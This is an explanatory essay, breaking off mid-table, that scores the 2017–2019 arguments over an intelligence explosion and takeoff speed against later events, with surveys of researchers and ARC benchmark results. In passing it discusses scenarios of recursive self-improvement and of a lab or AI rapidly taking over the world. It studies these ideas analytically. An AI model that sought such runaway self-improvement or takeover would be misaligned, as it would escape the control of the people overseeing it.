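# The intelligence explosion arguments of 2017 to 2019, scored against what happened

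## The intelligence explosion and the debate of 2017 to 2019

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems building better AI systems. The idea dates from the 1960s, and for decades most academics left it to internet forums, popular books and private workshops. Between 2017 and 2019 a handful of researchers, most of them writing on blogs, argued in unusual detail about whether such an explosion could happen and, if so, how much warning people would get. The speed matters because people could notice and fix problems during a rise that took decades, but would have to get things right beforehand if it took a week inside one laboratory.

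### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

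That is nearly the whole of the passage, and it skips some steps. With the missing ones filled in, it comes to this:

1. There is a general ability, intelligence, that covers all intellectual work, and people will build a machine with more of it than any human has.
2. Designing intelligent machines is intellectual work, so this machine can design a machine better than any that people can design, and better by a margin that matters.
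3. The new machine is a better designer too, so the next improvement is at least as large as the last, and so on down the line.
4. Nothing else that goes into building a machine holds the process up, so each generation arrives at least as quickly as the one before.
5. Therefore machine ability soon rises far beyond human ability.

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a stricter form in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguishes AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than any human) and AI++ (at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse). He argues from AI+ to AI++ by mathematical induction. The first machine more intelligent than its builder exceeds that builder by some amount, δ. If every machine that exceeds its builder by δ can build another that exceeds it by δ, the chain continues without end and eventually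 reaches an AI++.

This rests on the assumption that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis does not have to hold forever for the conclusion to follow. If each generation is 10 percent more capable than the one before, 49 generations give a hundredfold gain, even if improvement stops at the fiftieth.

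The induction doesn't establish how fast intelligence would rise, so Chalmers adds a separate premise that machines above the human level will run on hardware much faster than brains. Some earlier writers had treated speed as a separate cause of an explosion. Chalmers cites a 1996 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known defender of the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky supposes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by computer designers, who are themselves programs running on computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings takes four years in total. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers doubts that human brains are anywhere near the physical limit, which leaves room for a very large rise.

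Chalmers used "soon" to mean within decades, and his conclusion holds only if no disaster intervenes and nobody chooses to prevent it. Most people who took up the question in 2017 had much shorter periods in mind.

### Where the argument can fail

Chalmers thinks the argument for an intelligence explosion works even if there is no such thing as general ability. An opponent could say that chess, chemistry and judging people simply take different skills, so "more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning. Chalmers replies that the argument needs only one capacity that can be used to improve itself. He suggests programming, because a system that programs better than people do could write a system that programs better still. Whether other abilities would also improve depends on how closely they correlate with programming. Chalmers admits that this is a real question, and that the correlation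 is easier to believe for doing science than for being happy.

Someone who accepts general ability can still doubt that the gain at each step is large. A whole field, rather than one person, designs an AI system, using its tools and accumulated results, so a machine slightly cleverer than the cleverest researcher might add about as much as one more very good colleague. Chalmers also allows that talent for design may be only loosely related to intelligence. He concedes that for any scale on which the induction works, there is almost certainly another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails. The conclusion is interesting only if the scale matches what people ordinarily mean by "far more intelligent".

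Bottlenecks, meaning inputs that nobody can speed up along with the rest, can also limit how much faster progress becomes. Suppose a new model takes a year to produce, with six months spent on design and six on experiments and computation. Designers who worked instantly would cut the year to six months, but they could not cut it further unless they also found a way to need fewer experiments.

Lastly, the gains may shrink with each generation. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 percent increase in intelligence that yields only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Even if that series continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21 percent, too little to count as an explosion. The argument is therefore very sensitive to whether the gains shrink, since steady 10 percent gains would eventually bring the machines to a hundred times the starting level.

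### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI helps build its successor, whether humans still do most of the work or none of it. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of Codex, an OpenAI program that helps programmers write software. Codex might do 1 percent of the work of creating a new AI, and a later system might do 5 percent or 50 percent. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do anything a human can, would do all of it, faster than people and in as many copies as the hardware allows.

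The loop can therefore begin long before any machine matches humans in every ability. Chalmers noted in 2010 that a system well below human level could in principle start the loop if it could design improvements, though he thought this was less clear than for a system at human level.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long this takes, while "sudden" and "gradual" describe how smoothly ability rises. The participants did not keep these distinctions separate, which caused years of confusion. Raemon, in *‘Slow’ takeoff is a terrible term for ‘maybe even faster takeoff, actually’*, recalls assuming for a long time that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time, when the people who used the phrase mostly meant a smooth one, which can still be very fast.

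### From the 2008 debate to the texts of 2017 to 2019

Much of the vocabulary of this debate, and two of its main participants, come from an argument that Yudkowsky had with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. Their blog posts were collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can "take over the world". He asked why anyone who would not invest in such a company should believe in an AI that does the same. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but his group lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson thought this was because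 useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools did too little to help his team build better ones, and that the evolution of the human brain showed what a stronger feedback loop could do.

Nine years later a Go program reopened the argument. These are the main texts that followed, in order:

- October 2017. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted a new system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as evidence for his side of the 2008 dispute. Hanson wrote a reply.
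- November 2017. François Chollet, a Google engineer who had created Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, published "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Chollet held that all intelligence is specialised, that whole civilisations rather than individual minds produce AI, and that bottlenecks and diminishing returns keep self-improving systems to roughly linear progress.
- December 2017. Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Berkeley organisation where Yudkowsky works.) He set out to test Chollet's reasoning and said plainly that he was not making the full case for an explosion.
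- 23 February 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) went through the known reasons to expect a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. The project's staff found none of them convincing but called the question open.
- 24 February 2018. Katja Grace, in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), introduced that list, which she had started because the debate had changed so few minds.
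- 24 February 2018, by coincidence. Paul Christiano, in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), argued for a gradual rise, on the ground that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anybody builds the real thing, and that the worse version will already transform the world. Christiano was then a researcher at OpenAI.
- January 2019. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that an intelligence explosion could come from automating AI research task by task, with no self-improving agent anywhere in the process.
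- September 2019. Hanson, who had by then written a series of posts on whether innovation is "lumpy", gave an interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and that most progress comes in many small pieces.

Christiano was close to Hanson on the shape of the takeoff curve but far from him on most other questions, so the participants in the debate can't be sorted into believers and sceptics. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the "gradualist torch" as passing between them. Hanson expected a very long wait and thought the early alarm was a misuse of effort, while Christiano expected AI to remake the world on its way to AGI. Christiano's takeoff was "slow" only compared with Yudkowsky's. He meant that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within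 a single year, and even a four-year doubling would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

Drexler fits neither group. He accepted Good's feedback loop, saw "no obvious limits" to its pace, and objected only to the picture of one machine rewriting itself. He thought this picture encouraged scepticism, because people who cannot believe in the self-rewriting machine conclude that there is nothing to worry about, and he cited Chollet's essay as an example.

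The writers were also less certain than their titles suggest. Hanson said he had never considered a sudden local explosion a "zero probability scenario", but thought others overrated it. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet that science had advanced steadily in recent history rather than accelerating, and blamed human bureaucracies for the lack of acceleration. Grace found the arguments for a sudden jump weak, but said she was "probably missing things" because many people who had thought about the matter expected one. Chollet came closest to a flat denial, but he still expected superhuman AI eventually, built collectively over centuries.

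### AI as the authors knew it

Most of the AI systems discussed here are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a board position or a sentence, into an output. Engineers train a network by adjusting the numbers over many examples or practice games until the outputs are good. Running a network means using it after training. Drexler stressed that a person learns and acts at the same time with the same brain, while developers can train a system once, freeze it and release it as software that learns nothing more. Developers can also pool the experience of many copies and use it to train the next version.

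AI Impacts distinguished the computing power used to search for a design worth training from that used to train and run a system. People usually assume that the search takes far more computing power than training one system, and that training takes far more than running it. If so, whoever has the machines to find and train the first AGI can use them to run a great many copies of it.

The celebrated system of the period was AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced on 18 October 2017. Its predecessor had started from records of human games and used two networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. Yudkowsky reported that it passed the best human players after three days. About two years earlier, no program had come close to beating a professional. In December DeepMind followed it with AlphaZero. *Truth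 From Zero?* (2017), a post published that month, describes AlphaZero as an algorithm that can train a network for any two-player strategy game from the rules alone, given "copious hardware". Its games included chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Each game needed its own training run, and the resulting players could do nothing except play their game.

Progress outside games was real but narrow. Drexler's examples of what AI could do at the start of 2019 were translating languages, steering cars, recognising faces and beating Go masters, each of which required a different system. He wrote that the automation of AI research was accelerating and cited five papers from 2017. A typical achievement in that field was a program that searched for better network designs. Nobody had yet seen an AI system take over an afternoon of a researcher's work, let alone a month of it.

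Large language models, the technology that came to dominate the following years, had barely appeared. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design that nearly all such models use, in June 2017, a few months before Yudkowsky's post on AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, after Grace and Christiano had written, and announced GPT-2 in February 2019, a month after Drexler's report. GPT-2 could continue a paragraph in fluent English but often strayed from the subject in the next one. It was no use as an assistant, because a user who typed a request was likely to get back more text in the style of the request. Several of these writers had tried to imagine a general-purpose AI, but none of them had been able to use one,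 and ChatGPT came out three years after Hanson's interview.

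## How to score an argument about the future

An argument about the future can be right in three senses. Its forecast may have come true. It may have been valid, meaning that the conclusion follows if the premises are true. Or the mechanism that the writer named may have been the one at work. An argument is often right in one sense but not another. Chalmers's induction is valid, for example, but someone who rejects the proportionality thesis has no reason to accept its conclusion.

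An argument is hardest to score when only its forecast or only its mechanism turns out to be right. Suppose someone predicted in 2018 that AI would improve very quickly in the 2020s because AI programs would design their successors. If AI did improve that quickly, but only because companies bought a hundred times as many chips, the forecaster was right about the speed but wrong about the cause. Anyone who now trusts that forecaster about the 2030s is relying on a theory that didn't explain the 2020s. The mechanism can also be right when the forecast is wrong. AI might do a lot of the work of building its successor while capability rises no faster than before, because something else limits progress.

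### Predictions with an "if" in them

Most predictions in this debate are conditional. I. J. Good thought that an explosion would follow once somebody built a machine better than people at all intellectual work. A decade without such a machine is little evidence for or against him, whether human researchers make rapid progress in that time or not. Nobody can refute a conditional prediction until its condition occurs, so it shouldn't get credit before then.

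People can still test parts of a conditional argument even if its condition hasn't been met. Some premises are about things that already exist, such as how quickly research gets harder. The condition may also be partly met. If AI does a fifth of the research rather than all of it, progress should speed up somewhat, though people who disagree about bottlenecks will disagree about how much.

Forecasters can also record their predictions before the condition occurs. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, considered several hypothetical results about AI's ability to do AI research. For each result, they predicted how much progress would accelerate and how society would change. If one of those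 results occurs, somebody can check the predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a later round, in which a standing panel answered questions about the explosion mechanism itself. The arguments of 2017 to 2019 mostly contain no predictions that are this easy to check.

### Five verdicts and two dates

Each prediction gets one of five verdicts:

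- Held: the predicted thing happened, in the sense that a reader at the time would have given the words.
- Partly held: one separable part came true and another did not, or the direction was right and the size badly wrong.
- Failed: the condition occurred or the deadline passed, and the predicted thing did not happen.
- Not yet tested: the condition has not occurred, or the deadline is still to come.
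- Too vague to score: two fair readers who agreed about all the facts could still disagree about the verdict.

Each prediction gets two verdicts, one for the end of 2025 and one for December 2026, because some verdicts changed in between. With only the later date, a reader couldn't tell whether a prediction had looked right for years or only for the last few months. A prediction that missed a 2025 deadline stays "failed" even if the event happened in 2026, but one without a deadline can move from "not yet tested" to "held".

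### How much a success is worth

A prediction that came true may still be poor evidence for the theory behind it. The standard measure of how strongly evidence supports a theory is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the theory is true divided by its probability if a rival theory is true. Multiplying the prior odds on the theory by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence.

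Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a 20% chance, or odds of 1:4. Something then happens that had a probability of 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if its rival is true. The ratio of those probabilities is 2, so the odds double to 2:4 and the probability of the hypothesis rises to 33%.

Now suppose the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 instead. The ratio is then only 1.125, so the odds become 1.125:4 and the probability rises from 20% to 22%. The rise is small because the other side also expected the event, though the hypothesis's supporters will probably say that they predicted it. If the event had *not* happened, the ratio would have been 0.1 to 0.2, and the probability would have dropped to 11%, a much larger change.

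Successes also count separately only if they are independent. Ten independent successes, each with a ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 1,024 and take the same person from 20% to more than 99%. If all ten happened for one reason, such as heavy investment in computing, they are closer to a single success, and the person should stay near 33%.

Even careful scoring can fail to settle a disagreement. The research group Epoch AI checked a set of forecasts for AI in 2025 and compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. One year's results provide little evidence about what the two groups disagree on.

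Scoring an argument this way requires knowing the probabilities, but Yudkowsky, Hanson and the others seldom gave a number for an intermediate prediction. The scorer therefore has to guess what someone who believed the argument would have expected. Most disagreements about earlier attempts at scoring are about that guess.

### Track records and who has one

In the spring of 2022, users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy, abruptly moved their predicted date for a weak form of AGI earlier. Yudkowsky mocked them for moving in "excruciatingly predictable directions". In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) complained about this because he thought Yudkowsky was implying a superb record without having one. Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit whenever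 the market falls. To deserve any prestige, a forecaster has to register forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that people agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck.

Almost nothing in the 2017 to 2019 texts would pass. Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff comes closest on clarity, because economists measure how long the world economy takes to double.

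Yudkowsky replied in the comments that when he asked in April what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years, he had implied that it would move again, and that within a month it had moved by about the same amount again. He called this a "successful advance prediction". Eli Tyre objected that if the forecast had stayed put, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, added that most Metaculus users would also have expected a five-year shift at some point in the next three years. The date kept shifting in both directions, from June 2036 at one point in July 2022 to July 2043 in September, and later to March 2038. Further movement was likely whether or not Yudkowsky was right, so this is an example of the 0.9 against 0.8 case.

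In his defense of Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger noted that Yudkowsky had disagreed with Metaculus about one very hard question, which doesn't require a record on hundreds of unrelated ones. Many important claims are also hard to turn into a bet. Donald Hobson imagined someone in 1970 predicting that future progress would be in computers rather than rockets. That person is clearly right, but it is surprisingly hard to write a test that proves it. Jotto999 suggested using a basket of measures, such as each industry's share of the economy, the growth in computing power against the distance rockets travel, and the number of people who own a computer against the number who have flown in a rocket. No single measure captures the claim, but if they all support the same conclusion, there is little left to dispute. The same approach can make some of the vaguer predictions about AI testable.

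Christiano also joined in. He thought Yudkowsky had the better overall view in 2008, especially about how much AI would matter, but that a small team suddenly taking over the world looked even less plausible than it had then, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars. He and Yudkowsky had looked for things to bet on and settled on one, a mathematical olympiad, which Christiano expected to be mostly noise.

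### Choosing the examples

A few weeks later, Ben Garfinkel (2022) reviewed Yudkowsky's forecasts more harshly in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He gave six examples, which he himself called "cherry-picked". In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build a superhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. The other four examples were less clear-cut. They were the 2008 debate with Hanson, two arguments about AI risk that Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had overstated, and a failure to acknowledge the rest.

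Critics replied that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the first two predictions and had publicly disowned everything he wrote before 2002. One said anybody could compile such a list about any prominent person in the field. Another said this kind of review rewards keeping quiet, because people who never claim anything bold have no bad predictions to collect. Garfinkel later agreed that he should have explained how he came by the examples, but he stood by the distinction between having important ideas early and having reliable probabilities.

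It is fair to consider Yudkowsky's early predictions when deciding how far to trust him, but they have almost no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion will happen. The 2008 example does, because Garfinkel examined the reasoning as well as the outcome. Yudkowsky had imagined a small team with modest computers writing an AI that rewrites itself. When Hanson pressed him, he allowed that economic output might then rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. His reasons included that the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte and that humans have achieved far more than chimpanzees, which he attributed to a small difference in brain design. Garfinkel thought these reasons were far too weak for such an extreme forecast. That criticism would have been just as good in 2008, before anyone knew how AI would develop, so it depends less on hindsight than most.

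### The 2008 debate, scored in 2023

In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) tried to avoid cherry-picking by scoring a single document, the collected Hanson-Yudkowsky debate, which has some 700 pages and includes material up to 2013. 1a3orn took only the points on which the following fifteen years had supplied strong evidence, and asked whether events would have been more surprising to a reader who had believed Hanson or to one who had believed Yudkowsky. This comparison is an informal likelihood ratio, with each man serving as the baseline for the other.

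| Point in dispute | Closer to the truth, according to 1a3orn | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky (no) | Modern systems have no need of it |
| Will AI arrive before emulations, which are scanned brains run as software? | Yudkowsky (yes), by a little | AI advanced and emulation did not, but both men had been very unsure of dates |
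| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | Hanson (yes) | Engineers reuse trained networks for new tasks |
| Do improvements in one AI project help the others? | Hanson (yes) | A better transformer helps with speech, images and text |
| Do algorithms matter far more than compute? | Hanson (no) | Progress since 2012 needed ever more compute |
| Can a good design do without accumulated human knowledge? | Unclear | AlphaGo Zero threw it away, GPT-4 was full of it |
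| Does progress need a few big insights or many small ones? | Hanson (many), tentatively | GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in many small ways |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done "a little better", and could see a case for anything from a tie to a clear win. The compute item mattered most. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Someone who believed that would not have expected researchers to double training compute every six months for most of a decade.

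Commenters disputed nearly every item scored in Hanson's favor. On compute, one thought that sending modern research papers back to 2008 without the chips would have helped more than sending the chips. Another said that 1a3orn had been too kind to Hanson. This commenter argued that Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggested he expected intelligence to need custom engineering for each skill, and that if so, modern language models should have astonished him. Zack M. Davis had similarly argued under Jotto999's post that Hanson expected AI that could use Cyc "well before" AI that could use ordinary human writing.

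Cyc is also a good example of why a forecast and its mechanism should be scored separately. Hanson thought that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little, and today's models do depend on a huge amount of human knowledge. But they get it by training on text, and Cyc's approach, which he admired, failed.

In the argument over sharing, the scorer's paraphrase more or less decides the winner. If Hanson predicted that engineers would carry trained networks over from one task to another, he was right. Commenters took the question to be whether knowledge can be transferred between two separately trained language models, and Yudkowsky does much better on that reading. One model can train on the other's outputs, but averaging two networks generally works only if they share a starting point and some early training. The 2008 posts don't settle which of these the two men meant, because neither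 existed at the time, so the scorer has to choose a reading.

Memory is also unreliable. Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that people design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", which hinted that general designs can achieve a lot, and he took GPT-3 as confirmation. 1a3orn searched the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the claim, though Yudkowsky may have made it somewhere else. People who know how events turned out can easily remember having predicted them, or find a sentence in 700 pages of debate that fits. A reviewer of 1a3orn's post compared this to astrology, where the skill is in writing things that people will later read as correct.

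Davis thought that a judgment about whose worldview was "less surprised" is nearly as easy to rationalise as the worldview itself. The same is true of every verdict on these texts, including the later ones. The best protection is to take each writer's central claims, good and bad, from where the writer argued for them, and to ask what a reader at the time would have bet based on them. If there is no answer, the claim is too vague to score.

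### What AI researchers thought

Yudkowsky's disputed success was a prediction about Metaculus, so it concerned other people's opinions rather than AI itself. People often make the same substitution of opinions about AI for facts about AI when they use surveys of AI researchers.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the first survey in the series, predates the debate. The respondents were 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about a fifth of those contacted. Grace and colleagues asked them what would happen after "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also described the explosion argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in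 under five years, and asked how likely it was to be broadly correct. Of the respondents, 12% chose "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely".

Half of the respondents gave the argument at least an even chance. But Grace and colleagues summed up the prospect of explosive progress as "possible but improbable", because the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI would go from better than humans at everything to vastly better within two years. Both descriptions are accurate, so people on either side can quote the one that supports their view.

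Grace's team repeated the questions in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compared the three rounds, in each of which between about 200 and 400 people answered each of these questions:

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress 2 years after high-level machine intelligence | 20% | 20% | 20% |
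| The same, 30 years after | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| AI vastly better than humans 2 years after | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Opinions about when such machines would arrive hardly changed during the debate itself, but they did change later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey of 296 researchers, gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, much as in 2016. The 2022 round also gave 2060. The 2023 round, held after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, gave 2047, a shift of thirteen years in little more than a year. The answers about an explosion did not change, which makes some sense, because ChatGPT was evidence that human-level machines might arrive sooner but not of what would happen afterwards.

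If those survey answers had jumped, it would have shown only that researchers had changed their minds. They were reacting to the same products as everyone else, so counting both the products and the reaction as evidence would count the same thing twice. The answers also depend heavily on wording. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2116, though the two are nearly the same event. As Grace and colleagues point out, the respondents are experts in AI with no known skill at forecasting.

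The respondents may also not have thought very hard about the condition. In 2016 the median estimate for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 years among those educated in Europe to 124 years among those educated in North America. Ten years later, Field (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* and reported that those at the top companies worried more about automating their own job than any other. They can see unreleased systems, so their view deserves some weight. But they also work for companies that often tell the public they are on track for recursive self-improvement, and people can measure how fast the research actually goes.

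## Whether intelligence can be general

Good's argument depends on a machine that is better than people at all intellectual work. Chollet first objects that no single ability covers all intellectual work, so no machine can have more of it than people do. If he is right, the speed of AI research hardly matters, because the general ability that would grow explosively doesn't exist.

Yudkowsky quotes most of the argument in his reply for MIRI. It runs as follows:

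1. No method of solving problems does better than chance across all possible problems. This is the "no free lunch" theorem.
2. An intelligence is a method of solving problems, so it can be good only at problems of some particular kind.
3. Every intelligence that anyone has seen is specialised. A Go program is good at Go, an octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human.
4. The specialisation goes deep. A newborn human brain in the body of an octopus might not last more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never acquire language.
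5. So nobody can make a mind arbitrarily capable by improving its brain alone, just as nobody can raise a factory's output by speeding up the conveyor belt. The mind, its body and its surroundings have to develop together.

The first two steps rest on mathematics, and the others on facts about minds.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem concerns a method's average result over every possible problem of some kind, with each problem given equal weight. All methods have the same average, as long as none of them checks the same answer twice.

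Suppose, for example, that somebody sees two coin flips and has to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences of three flips. Each of the four possible pairs of first flips is followed by heads in one sequence and tails in another, so any rule for guessing, however clever, is right for exactly four of the eight. Likewise, any rule for guessing the thousandth flip after seeing 999 is right for exactly half of the possible sequences.

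Chollet stated the theorem more or less correctly, but it gives equal weight to every possible sequence of coin flips. Nearly all of these sequences are noise, in that no compression scheme can shorten more than one in a thousand of them by more than ten flips. Someone who thought all sequences were equally likely would still expect tails half the time after seeing a thousand heads in a row. The theorem doesn't apply to our world, where some patterns are more common than others.

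In *Quickies*, a December 2017 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and wrote that citing it to establish limits on AI was "not a promising sign". *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (Lacker, 2022) makes a good comparison between intelligence and physical fitness. If fitness meant performing well at an average point in the solar system, every human would score zero, because people can't do anything in outer space. LeBron James is still fitter than most people and would probably learn to juggle faster.

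### Yudkowsky's coin

Yudkowsky answers the first two steps by comparing several ways of predicting a coin that may be biased.

The simplest rule always gives heads a 73% chance. No other rule can beat it if the coin lands heads 73% of the time, but it never changes that prediction, even if the coin lands heads only 7% of the time.

Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

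(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and 151/227, or about 67%, after 150 heads and 75 tails. On the 73% coin, it does worse than the fixed rule at first, but it gets close within a dozen or so flips and nearly matches it after a couple of hundred. It also works on the 7% coin.

Laplace's rule ignores the order of the flips. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads approaches one-third, while a person soon predicts every flip. Yudkowsky ranks Solomonoff induction above the person. This theoretical method considers every sequence a computer could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Nobody can run it, but given enough flips it would learn any pattern that a program can produce.

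Each of these predictors does well in a wider range of worlds than the one before, so "more general" has a clear meaning. Yudkowsky also points out that the flexible ones lose very little when the coin turns out to be fair.

The example refutes the first two steps. It shows that a machine much more general than a person is consistent with the theorem, though not that anyone will build one.

### Bodies and surroundings

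Yudkowsky accepts that a mind depends on its surroundings. Human brains work on the Moon because it has a lot in common with the Earth, and they would fail in a universe where the past was no guide to the future. But he objects that Chollet shows that a mind needs some experience before it can handle a particular problem, and then writes as if it needed a great deal. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, we could conclude very little from that.

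He treats the octopus and the feral children in the same way. Perhaps the part of the brain that controls human movement could never manage eight arms, but people at a console could still learn to steer a robot octopus, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. As for the children, human vision also fails to develop in the dark, because evolution could rely on light. A brain's need for some input while it grows doesn't show how much of the adult's ability came from that input.

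That leaves a factual question about how far one system can stretch, and neither man could settle it in 2017.

### People with very high IQs

Chollet also pointed to people with IQs far outside the normal range. If the brain determined what people achieve, he argued, they would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable and would "take over the world", but they don't. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in the modern world, would probably achieve no more than a smart person does.

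Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who responded on his blog, agreed with part of this. He thought that the individuals who changed history seldom did it by intelligence alone, and pointed to William James Sidis, a child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. Aaronson replied "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?", but anecdotes like these don't settle much.

Yudkowsky's better reply is that people are too alike for the differences among them to show what a much greater intelligence could do. Someone who judged the limits of intelligence by the cleverest chimpanzees would have wrongly ruled out humans. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genetic components, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the components for what they do together. Complex abilities are therefore nearly universal within a species,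 and a genius has a slightly better version of the abilities everyone has. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster.

He adds that John von Neumann would have looked exactly as impressive whether or not a brain a hundred times the size of his could do astonishing things, so the likelihood ratio is about one. This is a slight overstatement, because if achievement rose very steeply among the cleverest people, Yudkowsky could fairly have counted that as evidence for his side. A gentle rise therefore has to count a little against him, but it is weak evidence about machines that differ from people far more than people differ from each other.

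Barak also noted that the argument doesn't depend on genius-level intelligence. A large and fast enough simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery. Chollet's point about individuals doesn't apply to that case.

Aaronson found "some valuable critiques" in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility, which computer science holds to a demanding standard. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the near-certainty of Ray Kurzweil, who predicts rapid technological change. Aaronson said he didn't know how much difference a few more orders of magnitude of processing power would make.

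### The ARC tests

Two years after denying that general intelligence exists, Chollet proposed a way to measure it. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills at unknown tasks, according to ARC Prize, the foundation he later started with Mike Knoop to run his tests. This doesn't quite contradict his earlier claim, because the tasks are ones that people can learn. But he concedes most of what Yudkowsky wanted, since his definition allows one system to be a more general learner than another.

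Each puzzle in the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic notions such as objects and counting. According to The Decoder, Chollet pitched the test as an antidote to deep learning, the training of large neural networks.

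ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) kept the format and made the puzzles harder. For ARC-AGI-3, Chollet (2026) replaced them with simple turn-based games. The player sees a grid and a set of legal moves but gets no instructions, and has to discover what counts as winning. The scoring divides the number of moves a person needs by the number the AI needs, then squares the result. In an example from eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, an AI that takes 100 steps where a human takes 10 gets 1%. An AI gets no extra credit for using fewer moves than the human.

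The scores for GPT-3, GPT-4o and o3 below come from a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2025 contest result, and *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 score.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
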